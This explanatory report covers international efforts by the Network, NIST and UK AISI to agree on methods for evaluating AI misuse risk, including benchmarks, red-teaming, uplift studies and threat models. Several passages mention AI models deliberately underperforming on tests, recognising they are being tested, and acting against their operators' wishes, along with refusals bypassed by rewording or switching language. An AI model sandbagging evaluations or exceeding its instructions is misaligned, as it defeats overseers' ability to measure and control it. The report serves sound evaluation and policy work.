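# International agreement on how to evaluate AI misuse risk, and why fast-changing methods make it hard

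## Misuse risk evaluations and the bodies trying to agree on them

A misuse risk evaluation is a test or study that gathers evidence about how likely people are to cause serious harm by deliberately using an AI model, and how severe that harm could be. Government institutes, AI companies and independent groups run these evaluations, mostly on the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and coding assistants. They focus mainly on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The results inform decisions about whether a company releases a model and with what protections. Since November 2024, nine countries and the European Union have been trying to agree on good evaluation methods through a body now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Its members have had to do this while the models and the methods for testing them change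 within months.

### What counts as misuse

Misuse risk is the likelihood and severity of harm that people deliberately use a model to cause. Intent distinguishes it from accidents and from what specialists call control problems. If a model gives a nurse the wrong dose and a patient falls ill, that is an accident. If a model with an ordinary office task breaks into a computer that its operator never told it to touch, that is a control problem, because the model acted against its operator's wishes. If the operator wanted the break-in, it is misuse. Governments made this distinction in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which listed "potential intentional misuse" separately from "unintended issues of control" (quoted in Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*).

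Outsiders cannot always tell misuse from an accident or a control problem. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), mentions an AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision) that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. This would be misuse if somebody had told the agent to send the tip, and an accident or a control problem otherwise. The same ability can also contribute to both kinds of risk. A model that is good at breaking into computers is useful to a criminal, and is also more troublesome if it departs from its instructions.

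Misuse differs from other AI risks because testers must consider an attacker. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes misuse risks as "not a function of the model alone". They also depend on the attackers' motives, resources and constraints, on how companies build the model into products, and on society's defences. A threat model, which some documents call a risk model, describes who would misuse an AI model, with what resources, through which steps and to what harm.

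The documents differ even in which harms they cover. The NIST draft covers weapons, cyberattacks, sexual abuse imagery of children and fake intimate images of real people. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI developers, covers only high-severity harms, especially those related to national security.

### The kinds of evidence

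The easiest evidence to gather comes from a benchmark, which is a fixed list of questions with a marking scheme. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a recent one, DualChem, which the data company Scale AI developed with the US government's testing centre. It has 600 chemistry questions, and a harmless example is how to synthesise a protein. Scale ran it on roughly 30 models, which got about half the answers right. The best model got about 67% right.

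In an agent task, the model must use tools to get something done, such as booking a flight on a website. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher, told the Associated Press that checking only the final booking can miss a serious mistake along the way. Agent tasks for cyberattacks are usually "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text.

In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and follow up whatever looks promising instead of working through a fixed list of tests. For example, a fraud investigator might spend a day trying to talk a shop's chatbot into a discount it should not give.

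A human uplift study measures uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already had. Researchers divide volunteers into a group with the model and a group without it, and compare the results. A study with a harmless task might ask beginners to grow baker's yeast in a laboratory, half with a model and a search engine and half with only the search engine.

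Safeguard tests measure how well a model's safeguards, such as refusals, filters and account monitoring, stop users from getting harmful help. For example, a tester could set a model to refuse all talk of chess, then count how many rewordings of a chess question still get an answer.

Question sets and agent tasks are dangerous-capability evaluations when they measure what the model itself can do in a harmful field, and red-teaming often serves the same purpose. Evaluations that take more resources tend to give stronger evidence. The Frontier Model Forum notes that automated tests run quickly but often give an incomplete picture, while expert red-teaming and uplift studies take people weeks of work but come closer to real conditions.

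### From a test score to a claim about risk

Suppose a developer learns that its new model answers 67% of the DualChem questions correctly. Nothing about danger follows from that directly.

The developer first has to establish that the score reflects what the model can do in chemistry. The score may be too high because the questions were in the model's training data. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, which is why the company held back DualChem's data. The score may also be too low if the model refuses questions it could have answered or, as the Frontier Model Forum warns, deliberately underperforms. Another possible reason for a low score is that the testers put too little effort into elicitation, the use of prompts, tools and computing budget to bring out what a model can do.

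If the capability is real, the next question is how much it helps a given attacker. A professional chemist gains little from answers she already knows, while a novice might gain a lot or might find the same material in a library. NIST limits its draft to marginal risk, the additional risk that a model introduces, and notes that bad actors may already have better tools.

Working filters reduce what an attacker can get from a model, so evaluators also have to test the filters to measure by how much. NIST calls safeguards "often underdeveloped and brittle", because models that decline a harmful request will often comply once someone rewords it. When models in Scale's trial recognised that a question could serve good or bad ends, they still answered it in most cases.

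The last factor is the likelihood and size of the harm itself. An attack usually requires a series of tasks, and a model helps with only some of them. If a plot has five stages and a model makes one easier, the plotters still need materials, a place to work and a means of delivery. According to NIST, existing controls on dangerous materials may affect the real risk much more than the model does. AI testing cannot determine whether such plotters exist or how many people they could hurt.

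Each of these links needs its own evidence, because a better chemistry exam doesn't test the filters, and even a flawless filter test doesn't show whether anyone would have gained from the answers. The inference can also fail early. NIST cautions that inexpensive benchmarks may suggest a dangerous capability that disappears when testers move to more realistic conditions.

Developers rarely work through every link for every model. The Frontier Model Forum describes several ways to stop sooner. A developer can compare the new model with an older one that it has already judged safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the developer can apply the same judgment to it, though any mistake in that judgment will carry over. For a stronger model, the developer can look for a bottleneck, an ability that experts believe a novice lacks and would need to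 cause severe harm, such as practical laboratory skill. If the model cannot supply that ability, the developer may treat the risk as low even if the model does well on other tests. This works only if the experts chose the right bottleneck, a limitation the Forum acknowledges. If no bottleneck remains, developers can have novices simulate a large part of an attack, with and without the model.

Many large developers tie the outcome of an evaluation to a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which they promise stronger protection or a halt. A model's poor result can settle the question at the first link, provided the testers tried hard enough to get a good one, but a good result leaves every later link unresolved.

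### Who does the testing

The British government set up a taskforce on advanced models in April 2023 and by November had turned it into the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Araujo and colleagues wrote in October 2024 that it had around £100 million in funding up to 2030 and dozens of researchers. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and housed it in NIST. That institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) in 2025 and, by October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST, its tasks include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations that focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its earlier test reports and guidance carry the name CAISI.

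The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the American centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

Neither institute is a regulator, so both depend largely on companies' willingness to give them access. The EU AI Office, by contrast, enforces the EU's AI law across the European market and also evaluates models. Singapore gave the job to an existing government-backed body, the Digital Trust Centre, which became the Singapore AI Safety Institute in 2024.

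Neither developers nor government agencies can do the whole evaluation well alone. Developers hold the models and know most about how they work. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have published frameworks that connect test results to decisions about release. But developers often lack knowledge of the weapons. Information about biological and chemical weapons may be closely guarded, and NIST warns that companies may have no access to the people who understand it. Government agencies can study such risks in classified settings.

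The rest of the field consists of independent evaluators, including companies such as Scale and research non-profits such as METR, which tests how well AI agents carry out long technical tasks. Their position is weaker than company announcements suggest, because the large developers can limit what these evaluators see or stop using them altogether, according to the Associated Press.

### How the Network came about

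The plan for a network dates from the AI summit in Seoul, where ten countries and the European Union declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network" in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). The US departments of Commerce and State hosted its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the membership was the same in July 2026. No Chinese body is a member. Germany and Italy signed the statement in Seoul but are not members in their own right, and Kenya joined without having signed it.

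The United States was the group's first chair. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the group was then called, named four areas of work: research, common best practices for testing, shared approaches to interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Misuse was only one of the group's concerns. At the launch, members put most of the new research money into synthetic content, such as faked images. American, British and Singaporean experts led the first joint test, which examined a Meta model's general academic knowledge, tendency to invent facts and command of several languages, but did not test for misuse.

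The members met again in San Diego in December 2025 and adopted the present name. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus on the science of measurement, and announces that Britain would become Network Coordinator. The trade publication MLex noted the missing word in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). As coordinator, UK AISI led the work of turning the members' discussions into written guidance. The first best-practice document was complete by the Network's meeting in Seoul in July 2026.

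### Why governments want a common practice

The most practical reason to agree on evaluation methods is to make results comparable. Suppose British testers report that one model solves 40% of a set of security exercises, and Singaporean testers report 60% for another. If the first team allowed one attempt at each exercise and the second allowed ten, nobody can tell from these figures which model is more capable. The launch fact sheet, NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, reports from the first joint test that small differences in method could affect the results. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) gives better comparability as the expected benefit of agreement.

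Governments also want to avoid repeating each other's work. The fact sheet for the launch refers to less duplication, and the signatories in Seoul wanted to "maximise efficiency". Sharing the work could greatly help a country that has no chemical weapons specialists to spare, because it could use another member's findings.

Sharing evaluation results between countries only works if officials trust tests they did not run. A company may offer the same model in every member country, and if each government requires its own tests, the company faces what the American hosts of the network's launch called a "patchwork of global governance". The hosts were as worried about innovation as about safety. Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, argued at the launch that safety builds trust, which speeds adoption, as Jackson (2024) reports in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss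 AI Safety*. The US government has since added its own aims. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence" among the purposes of American participation.

The members have formally promised each other little. Under their mission statement, joint work on testing "may include" sharing the results of domestic evaluations "as appropriate", and no member has to accept a result from abroad.

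## How far international agreement has got

The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science agree on the general steps of a good evaluation and on much of what evaluators should record. They have published no agreement on which tests to use for misuse risk, or on what result would make a model too dangerous to release. Their first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), covers only tests that software can mark, which leaves out most of what a misuse risk evaluation needs.

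### Five levels of agreement

Countries can agree on evaluations at five levels. These are, roughly from easiest to hardest, vocabulary, process, reporting, test method and threshold. Suppose two countries want to know whether AI models help burglars pick locks. They agree on vocabulary if both mean the same thing by terms like "elicitation" and "safeguard". They agree on process if both write down their objective before testing and keep logs of every run. They agree on reporting if both publish the same details, such as the number of attempts per lock and the margin of error. They agree on test method if both use the same fifty locks and allow the same number of attempts. They agree on a threshold if both decide that any model that helps beginners open thirty of the fifty locks needs stronger safeguards.

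Countries have to give up more at each level of agreement. A team can adopt a common process and still keep its own tests. To share a test method, it has to hand over its materials or accept somebody else's, and both countries have to be worried about the same threats. To set a threshold, they also have to agree on how much risk they will tolerate, which they can't determine by testing. Agreement doesn't always follow this order. Governments can agree in general terms that no model should help a beginner build a chemical weapon, long before they have a test that could show whether a model does.

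Agreements also differ in how binding they are. Anyone may ignore voluntary guidance. A recognised standards organisation, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), adopts a formal technical standard through a fixed procedure. The standard is usually precise enough for an auditor to check whether a company complies, but the company may ignore it unless a contract or a law requires compliance. A legal duty binds the company whether or not it agreed, and an authority can enforce it.

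Nearly all the documents on misuse risk evaluation are voluntary guidance. NIST took a first step towards a formal standard in 2025, when it released an outline for a "zero draft" on AI testing. It wants the planned text to fit with ISO and IEC standards and describes it as an "overarching framework" that helps practitioners design their own approach, so even a finished standard would mostly cover process. The EU comes closest to a legal duty. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which supports the EU's AI law, requires valid and reproducible evaluations, though such a requirement can still leave open which tests a company runs.

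Even the vocabulary differs. The Network uses "capability elicitation" for what NIST calls "performance optimisation" in its guidance on benchmarks. It also uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, and notes that others call this a benchmark and keep "evaluation" for the whole testing effort. "The model passed two evaluations" can therefore mean two question sets or two long investigations. An executive order mentioned in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* now requires American agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents. NIST is still working on definitions. One of its drafts, by Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, sets out terms for attacks on AI systems and defences against them, so that later standards can use a common language. These differences are a minor problem, since a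 short glossary would clear up most of them.

### The statement of February 2026

After meeting in San Diego, the members listed eight points of consensus and five open questions, which UK AISI published in February 2026 in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

Five of the eight points mainly concern process. Evaluators should decide a test's purpose before they build or run it. They should match the test conditions to that purpose, which may mean eliciting a model's best possible performance or imitating ordinary use. They should check the quality of their work, for instance by reading transcripts, even when resources are short. They should make their results more robust by estimating uncertainty and using realistic tools and budgets. They should also consider other languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently in them. For example, a model might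 refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Swahili.

The other three points concern reporting. Evaluators should explain their methods and choices well enough for others to repeat the work. They should describe each evaluation separately, including the elicitation effort behind it, and put the main findings in words that non-specialists can follow.

Few evaluators would object to any of the eight points, which limits how much the agreement settles. Two institutes could follow all of them, test whether the same model can help with cyberattacks, and reach opposite conclusions because one allowed the model ten times the computing budget. If both reported their budgets, as the consensus recommends, readers could at least see why the conclusions differ.

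The open questions are more relevant to the difficulties of evaluating misuse. The members did not agree on whether evaluations should use risk models, UK AISI's term for threat models. Some participants pointed out that evaluations do not always measure risk, for example when they record a model's performance on a public benchmark. That is a reasonable objection to requiring risk models for every evaluation, but a misuse risk evaluation needs one because a test score alone doesn't measure danger. A year earlier, NIST had put risk models, which it calls "threat profiles", under the first objective of its misuse guideline.

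The members also left open how evaluators should test whole AI systems rather than models alone. This affects any estimate of what an attacker could get, because filters and account monitoring are part of the system around the model. Nor did they settle what evaluators should share, since a detailed account of a method can help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. They expected sharing to be less of a problem for harmless capabilities, so the question matters most for misuse. They also had no common answer on what to prioritise when time and money are short, or on how flexible a report template should be.

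Individual members have since taken up at least three of these questions. Singapore's institute, in a post on testing systems summarised by the AI Security Institute, recommends realistic test environments and metrics that capture both the result and how the system reached it. The French institute advises evaluators with few resources to work out first which decision their results will inform, then start with light tests and go deeper only if these show a signal. On disclosure, the Canadian institute argues for openness, with exceptions for sensitive material, in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry ministry (ISED). Each post comes from a single institute, so none represents a consensus.

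The British and American governments gave the February statement different titles. The British title refers to "AI evaluations" in general, while NIST presents the same points as consensus on "automated evaluations". The Network's guidance five months later covered only automated evaluations.

### The guidance of July 2026

The Network wrote its guidance for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build. The guidance covers the steps of a test in order, from the objective to the search for errors.

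Evaluators first state why they are testing. They then define the ability they want to measure, such as answering graduate-level science questions, and say which aspects they are leaving out. If the ability has several parts, they should measure each one separately so that one doesn't distort another. They also have to justify the claim that the test measures this ability, a problem called construct validity. For example, a chemistry test in very difficult English may measure reading as much as chemistry.

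The next step is to choose among existing benchmarks. Evaluators should read some of the questions, check whether the difficulty suits the models, and consider whether the answers could have been in the models' training data. Those who test the most advanced models should also check for saturation, which occurs when the best models score so high that their results no longer show which is better.

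Evaluators then design the protocol, which covers every procedure from wording the prompts to scoring the answers. The Network says they should score every model's answers by the same criteria, but it allows prompts and settings to vary when the aim is to find the best each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may make another perform worse.

During elicitation, evaluators try out prompts and settings and record what they changed, why, and with what effect. If they keep adjusting a prompt until a model does well on certain questions, part of the improvement may come from quirks of those questions. The Network therefore recommends splitting the test items into three sets. Evaluators use an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items to see how the model behaves, and a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, to improve the prompts and settings. The remaining 20–30% form the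 evaluation set, which they don't use until tuning is complete. The reported score comes only from this last set. According to the Network, reporting results on the same items used for tuning is "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

Splitting the questions this way makes the final score less precise. Suppose a test has 200 questions, and the evaluators use 4 for exploration, 150 for tuning and 46 for the final score. If the model gets half of the 46 right, the usual formula gives a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. With all 200 questions, it would be about 7 points. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more, so evaluators with a very large test could tune on a much smaller share. Misuse tests are often too small for that because specialists have to write the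 questions. Under the Network's percentages, even DualChem, the American chemistry benchmark with 600 questions, would have only 120 to 180 left for the final score.

The Network asks evaluators to document and justify most other choices, but does not tell them what to choose. These choices include the number of attempts, how much the model may reason before it answers, and whether its safeguards are on. Two teams could make opposite choices about safeguards and both follow the guidance, although a reader of their reports could see why the scores differ. The agreement therefore mainly covers process, along with some reporting, and only occasionally test method.

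Its rules on logs are among its most concrete. Evaluators should begin with small runs to catch mistakes early, and keep a full record of the model's inputs, outputs and interactions with the test environment. If another AI model marks the answers, they should keep its logs too. Each record should include the model version, the company that served the model, the exact version of the test code and all relevant settings. Labels should show whether a run was for debugging, tuning or the final result.

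An average score hides differences that matter for misuse. A model that refuses half the questions can have the same score as one that gets half of them wrong, but an attacker who finds a way around the refusals gains only from the first. Another team can use the logs to tell these cases apart.

The last step, debugging, runs alongside the others. Evaluators read transcripts, especially of failures and strange answers, to look for cases where the model found the answers online or exploited a flaw in the marking. They also check that the copy of the model they tested is not faulty, for instance by comparing early results with the developer's published scores. If a model remarks that it is being tested, evaluators should report this and discuss how it might affect the result. The Network acknowledges that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that researchers have no settled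 way yet to measure this.

### What the guidance leaves out

The Network excludes eight things from the document:

- red-teaming and other tests of safeguards
- agentic evaluations (agent tasks)
- assessments that need experts to judge whether a model performs at a professional level
- propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- human uplift studies
- open-world evaluations, an emerging method that the Network leaves to other authors
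- the construction of new tests
- the interpretation of results

These exclusions leave out most of the work of evaluating misuse risk. An institute that wants to know whether a new model would help a beginner make a chemical weapon can use the guidance to choose a chemistry benchmark, tune the prompts and keep proper records. If the public benchmarks have leaked into the model's training data, the institute may need to write a private one, which the guidance doesn't cover. The guidance also doesn't cover asking chemists whether the model's advice would work in a laboratory, testing whether beginners do better with the model, or trying to get past the model's filters. It includes no method for deciding what the results mean for the risk of an attack.

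The gap is just as wide for cyberattacks. The Network lists assessing a model's cyber misuse risk as an example of a reason to run an evaluation, but the usual tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks are agent tasks, which are out of scope. The Network points out that many of the recommended practices also apply to agent tasks, but it leaves the additional problems, such as how to build a practice system and which tools to give the model, to other documents.

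Benchmarks are the only main kind of evidence about misuse risk that the guidance fully covers. Propensity tests are probably the least serious omission for misuse, because a person directs the model and the model's own tendencies mainly affect whether it refuses.

The Network says it chose this narrow scope because it expects automated tests to be among the first that new third-party evaluators run, and because evaluators can apply them consistently to many models. It also says that other groups have already written guidance on some of the excluded subjects, and it refers readers to NIST and METR for agents and to the research organisation RAND for uplift studies. It recommends that evaluators combine automated tests with other kinds.

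These reasons make sense for a document meant to help businesses and governments adopt AI with confidence. One of its examples is a hiring tool, where an employer has to choose between missing good candidates and letting weak ones through. The exclusions are therefore poor evidence that the members disagree about red-teaming or uplift studies, which they may not have got to yet. But the exclusions aren't evidence of agreement either, and anyone who cites the July document as an international consensus on misuse testing overstates what the members have agreed.

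The AI Security Institute announced after the Seoul meeting that the members would work on further best practices "with particular attention given to agentic capabilities". They have some shared experience with agents from a third joint testing exercise, though UK AISI's list of participants does not include the United States. Guidance on agents would help with cyber misuse in particular, but as of early December 2026 the Network does not appear to have published it.

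### The American drafts

The United States has gone further on misuse, but only in drafts. NIST's guideline *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1) sets seven objectives for developers: identify possible misuse, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it, monitor actual misuse and disclose how they have done all this.

NIST recommends that developers start with inexpensive tests that could show a model lacks a dangerous ability, then move to more expensive and precise ones if the results are inconclusive or worrying. It says developers should do what they can to raise the model's performance during testing, including giving it extra software and further training. If a real attacker could put in more effort than the testers did, developers should account for the difference when they interpret the score.

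NIST applies the same logic to safeguard tests. It says a red team should have at least as much information about the model as an attacker would, and should match the attacker's skills, time and resources as far as possible. If the team falls short on any of these, the developer can compensate by making the team's task easier, for example by dividing it into smaller pieces. None of this is in the Network's guidance.

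NIST published the first draft of its guideline on managing misuse risk in July 2024 and the second in January 2025, after more than 70 experts had commented. *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* describes the changes. The second draft adds an appendix on existing ways to measure misuse risk and two that apply the guideline to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological misuse. NIST also put more emphasis on marginal risk, adapted the text for developers of open models, which anyone can download, and added advice for other organisations, such as cloud providers, websites that host models, and outside evaluators.

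The three appendices matter most for international agreement because they move beyond general process and closer to test methods. The appendix on chemical and biological misuse is about sixteen pages long, compared with about twenty for the main text. But NIST sets no common threshold, and instead asks developers to consider risks in light of their own risk tolerance, which may reflect their legal obligations. It also accepts that other practices may work as well as the ones it proposes, and says that best practices for evaluating capabilities and measuring misuse risk "remain in flux".

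NIST does not appear to have issued a final version of its guidelines on managing misuse risk. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* records nothing after the consultation closed on 15 March 2025. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) lists the text as a second public draft, though this is weak evidence because NIST last updated that page in January 2025.

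The NIST draft that has had more international influence, AI 800-2, is about automated benchmarks rather than misuse specifically. NIST released it on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST describes the practices as voluntary and "preliminary". It also asked readers which practices were established and which were only emerging. The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's guidance has sections corresponding to the first two parts but not the third, although three of the members' eight points of consensus in February concerned reporting.

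AI 800-2 also appears to still be a draft. The Network cited the initial public version when it built on AI 800-2 in July 2026, so the members' first international guidance rests partly on a national text that may still change.

NIST has since begun to write about several subjects that the Network left out. In August 2026 it released AI 200-2, a draft framework for organisations that want to build their own evaluations, as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) reported in *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). In November NIST released SP 2400-801, a draft on how to evaluate uplift, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"). The table compares the Network's guidance with these drafts.

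| Part of a misuse risk evaluation | Does the Network's July 2026 guidance cover it? | American draft that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the attacker and the harm | Only in passing | NIST AI 800-1 |
| Running an existing benchmark | Yes | NIST AI 800-2 |
| Building a new test | No | NIST AI 200-2, according to ANSI |
| Agent tasks | No, but planned next | NIST AI 800-2, in part |
| Red-teaming safeguards | No | NIST AI 800-1 |
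| Human uplift studies | No | NIST SP 2400-801 |
| Analysing and reporting results | Only in part | NIST AI 800-2 |
| Setting a threshold | No | None; NIST AI 800-1 leaves it to developers |

A national draft can quickly become the basis of international guidance. Less than six months passed between the release of AI 800-2 and the Network's document. The same could happen with the uplift draft, but NIST is accepting comments on it until 22 February 2027, and no other member has to adopt it. Other countries may also find it harder to accept than the benchmark guidance, because an uplift study requires choosing which attacker the volunteers are meant to represent, a choice that AI 800-2 largely avoids.

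## Threat models: which harm a test stands for

Evaluators use a threat model to decide what a test should imitate. Without one, an AI model's high score on hacking exercises could be evidence that it would help a teenager, a ransom gang or an intelligence service, and these attackers need very different kinds of help. The attackers that governments and developers expect have also changed considerably since 2023.

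### The parts of a threat model

In its draft guideline on misuse, NIST asks developers to identify the attacker, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, how much the model's abilities matter to each task, and the harm itself. The attacker's resources and the target appear separately, in the draft's advice on assessing risk and testing safeguards.

An attacker's resources include skill, time, money, equipment and the kind of access they have to the model. Someone who uses a chatbot through the company's website has to get past its filters, while someone who has stolen the model or downloaded an open one can run it without them. Evaluators therefore need to test the model with its filters on for the first attacker and without them for the second.

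The target matters because defences vary. A model that can break into a neglected office server may fail against a bank whose staff monitor the network around the clock.

The chain of tasks shows where a language model could help. A fraudster who wants to empty strangers' bank accounts has to find victims, win their trust, obtain their passwords and move the money without the bank noticing. A language model could help a lot with winning trust and hardly at all with moving the money. A test of persuasive writing would then cover one task in the chain, and readers can see which one from the threat model.

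NIST asks developers to estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The likelihood depends partly on how many people might try to cause it. For example, 1,000 beginners might each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of carrying out some attack, while ten trained teams each have a 1-in-5 chance. If a new model doubled everyone's chances, the expected number of successful attacks would rise by one among the beginners and by two among the teams.

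NIST wants developers to write their threat models before they train the model, using evidence from similar models already in use, case studies and expert opinion. They should also record why they think their list of threat models covers enough, and plan how to add to it.

### Changing one part changes the test

In one threat model, a beginner wants to lock a hospital's records and demand a ransom. He has a laptop, a chatbot subscription and no experience, and he wants the model to explain each step. Evaluators could test this with an uplift study in which beginners attack a practice network.

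This test reveals little about the risk from a trained team of attackers, who already know most of what the chatbot would explain. They would gain more from a model that finds software flaws nobody has noticed, or that does a week's work in a day. To measure that, evaluators would have to give experienced security researchers unfamiliar software and record how many more flaws they find with the model, or how much time they save.

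If the model acts as an agent, a beginner attacker's lack of skill matters much less. The evaluators can then give the practice network to the model itself to see how far it gets and how often it needs a person's help.

In biology, a beginner who wants to produce a known disease agent probably lacks practical laboratory skill, so a suitable test has beginners do harmless laboratory work with and without the model. A trained team has that skill but may be stuck on a difficult research problem, so specialists could judge how much the model helps them with harmless problems of similar difficulty. If the model is an agent, evaluators can check whether it completes a harmless project with scientific software. But success would be weaker evidence of misuse risk than it is for cyberattacks, because an agent can carry out much of an intrusion from a computer, while somebody still has to obtain and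 handle biological materials.

| Threat model | Suitable cyber test | Suitable biology test |
|---|---|---|
| A beginner who gets advice | Beginners attack a practice network, with and without the model | Beginners do harmless laboratory work, with and without the model |
| A trained team that gets advice | Security researchers look for flaws in unfamiliar software, with and without the model | Specialists work on hard but harmless research problems with the model |
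| A beginner who directs an agent | The agent attacks a practice network with little human help | The agent carries out the computer work in a harmless project |

A test that doesn't match the threat can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. A test with beginners may miss the value of advice that they can't follow but that would save a trained team weeks. An agent that easily breaks into a practice system may fail against a real hospital's defences. In its draft, NIST gives the example of a criminal organisation and a nation state, which might use automated discovery of software flaws in different ways, so one ability can require two threat models.

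Evaluators can rarely imitate the attacker exactly. NIST points out that realistic imitation may be too dangerous or unethical, so evaluators often use a harmless substitute task. For tests of safeguards, NIST recommends a substitute that is at least as easy as the real harm. If a capable team fails at that task, that is some evidence that attackers would fail to cause the real harm. If the substitute is harder than the real attack, the team's failure shows very little.

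### Whether evaluations should rest on threat models

When the Network left this question open in February 2026, UK AISI described a risk model as a theory of how the characteristic being measured could lead to real-world harm. A risk model is slightly broader than a threat model because it also covers accidents, which have no attacker.

According to UK AISI, the best risk models tie evaluations to concrete scenarios instead of abstract capabilities. They can also keep evaluators from choosing tests for convenience. In its July guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automating marking creates pressure to measure whatever software can easily score. Software can mark a multiple-choice chemistry exam in seconds, but it can't determine whether an amateur could follow the model's instructions in a garage. Evaluators who have written down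 that they are concerned about amateurs will find it harder to present the exam result as an answer to that question.

Participants in the Network's discussions pointed out that many useful evaluations are not about risk. A general measurement can also serve several threat models, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Tying a test closely to one situation can make its results less useful elsewhere. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues that tests should reflect a system's purpose, users and setting, but acknowledges that such results are difficult to compare across deployments. The post is mainly about products such as customer-service chatbots, but the same would apply to misuse. For example, a test built around attacks on Singaporean banks may be of limited use to Kenya.

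A more serious objection for misuse is that the threat model may be wrong. People can use a general-purpose model in fields its developer never considered, and NIST acknowledges that this makes misuse difficult to anticipate. An evaluator who tests carefully for one imagined attack may miss another, and a detailed scenario can make the result look more relevant than it is. Even supporters of the method criticise how people practise it. *A call for better risk modelling* (Jan and Charbel, 2025) says that the current state of the art has severe flaws, though it concludes that more people should work on it.

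A threat model can also go out of date. NIST's answer is to revise the list as evidence comes in, and to compare earlier predictions with what people did with similar models. This should work reasonably well for fraud and common cyberattacks, which happen often enough to leave evidence. It will work less well for biological attacks, which are so rare that a year without one does almost nothing to show whether the threat model was right.

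These objections are good reasons not to rely on a single threat model. But evaluators still need at least one when they make a claim about misuse, because a claim that a model is safe to release already assumes something about who might attack and how. An evaluator who leaves the assumption unstated can be just as wrong, and readers will have more trouble noticing. The Network's own guidance takes a similar position. It says that when a benchmark measures only something related to what evaluators want to know, they should use threat models, use cases and specialist knowledge to justify the connection.

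The AI Security Institute listed three posts on open questions in July 2026, but none deals with this one. The EU's rules and contracts nevertheless show which side it favours. Its code of practice requires companies to carry out state-of-the-art risk modelling, according to Jan and Charbel. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reports that the EU AI Office has also hired a consortium to model emerging cyber threats and develop evaluation tools. Its members are the consulting firms Capgemini and Wavestone and France's national testing laboratory. ITPro notes that the code did not specify how to test systems, so the consortium's work could fill much of that gap. The Technopolis Group, another contractor, says it will develop risk models and "tailored evaluations" for sociotechnical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI.

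In both contracts the same team models the threat and builds the tests. The tests are therefore more likely to fit the threat model, but any mistake in the threat model may also carry over into the tests. If the AI Office uses these tests to enforce the law, companies that sell models in Europe will have to take its threat models seriously, even though the Network has not adopted them.

### How the expected attack changed from 2023 to 2026

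In October 2023, the main public fear was that chatbots would give dangerous knowledge to people who lacked it. President Biden's executive order on AI, which NIST quotes in its draft, defined a dangerous model partly as one that could lower the barrier for "non-experts" to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Evaluators could examine this threat by asking a model about dangerous subjects and by testing whether it refused to answer. General academic exams were already a poor guide, because a model could do well in history and mathematics without knowing anything that would help someone poison people.

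The order also mentioned powerful cyberattacks that automatically find and exploit software flaws. So officials had considered attacks that needed less human involvement, but the chatbots of 2023 could do little unless a person carried out their advice.

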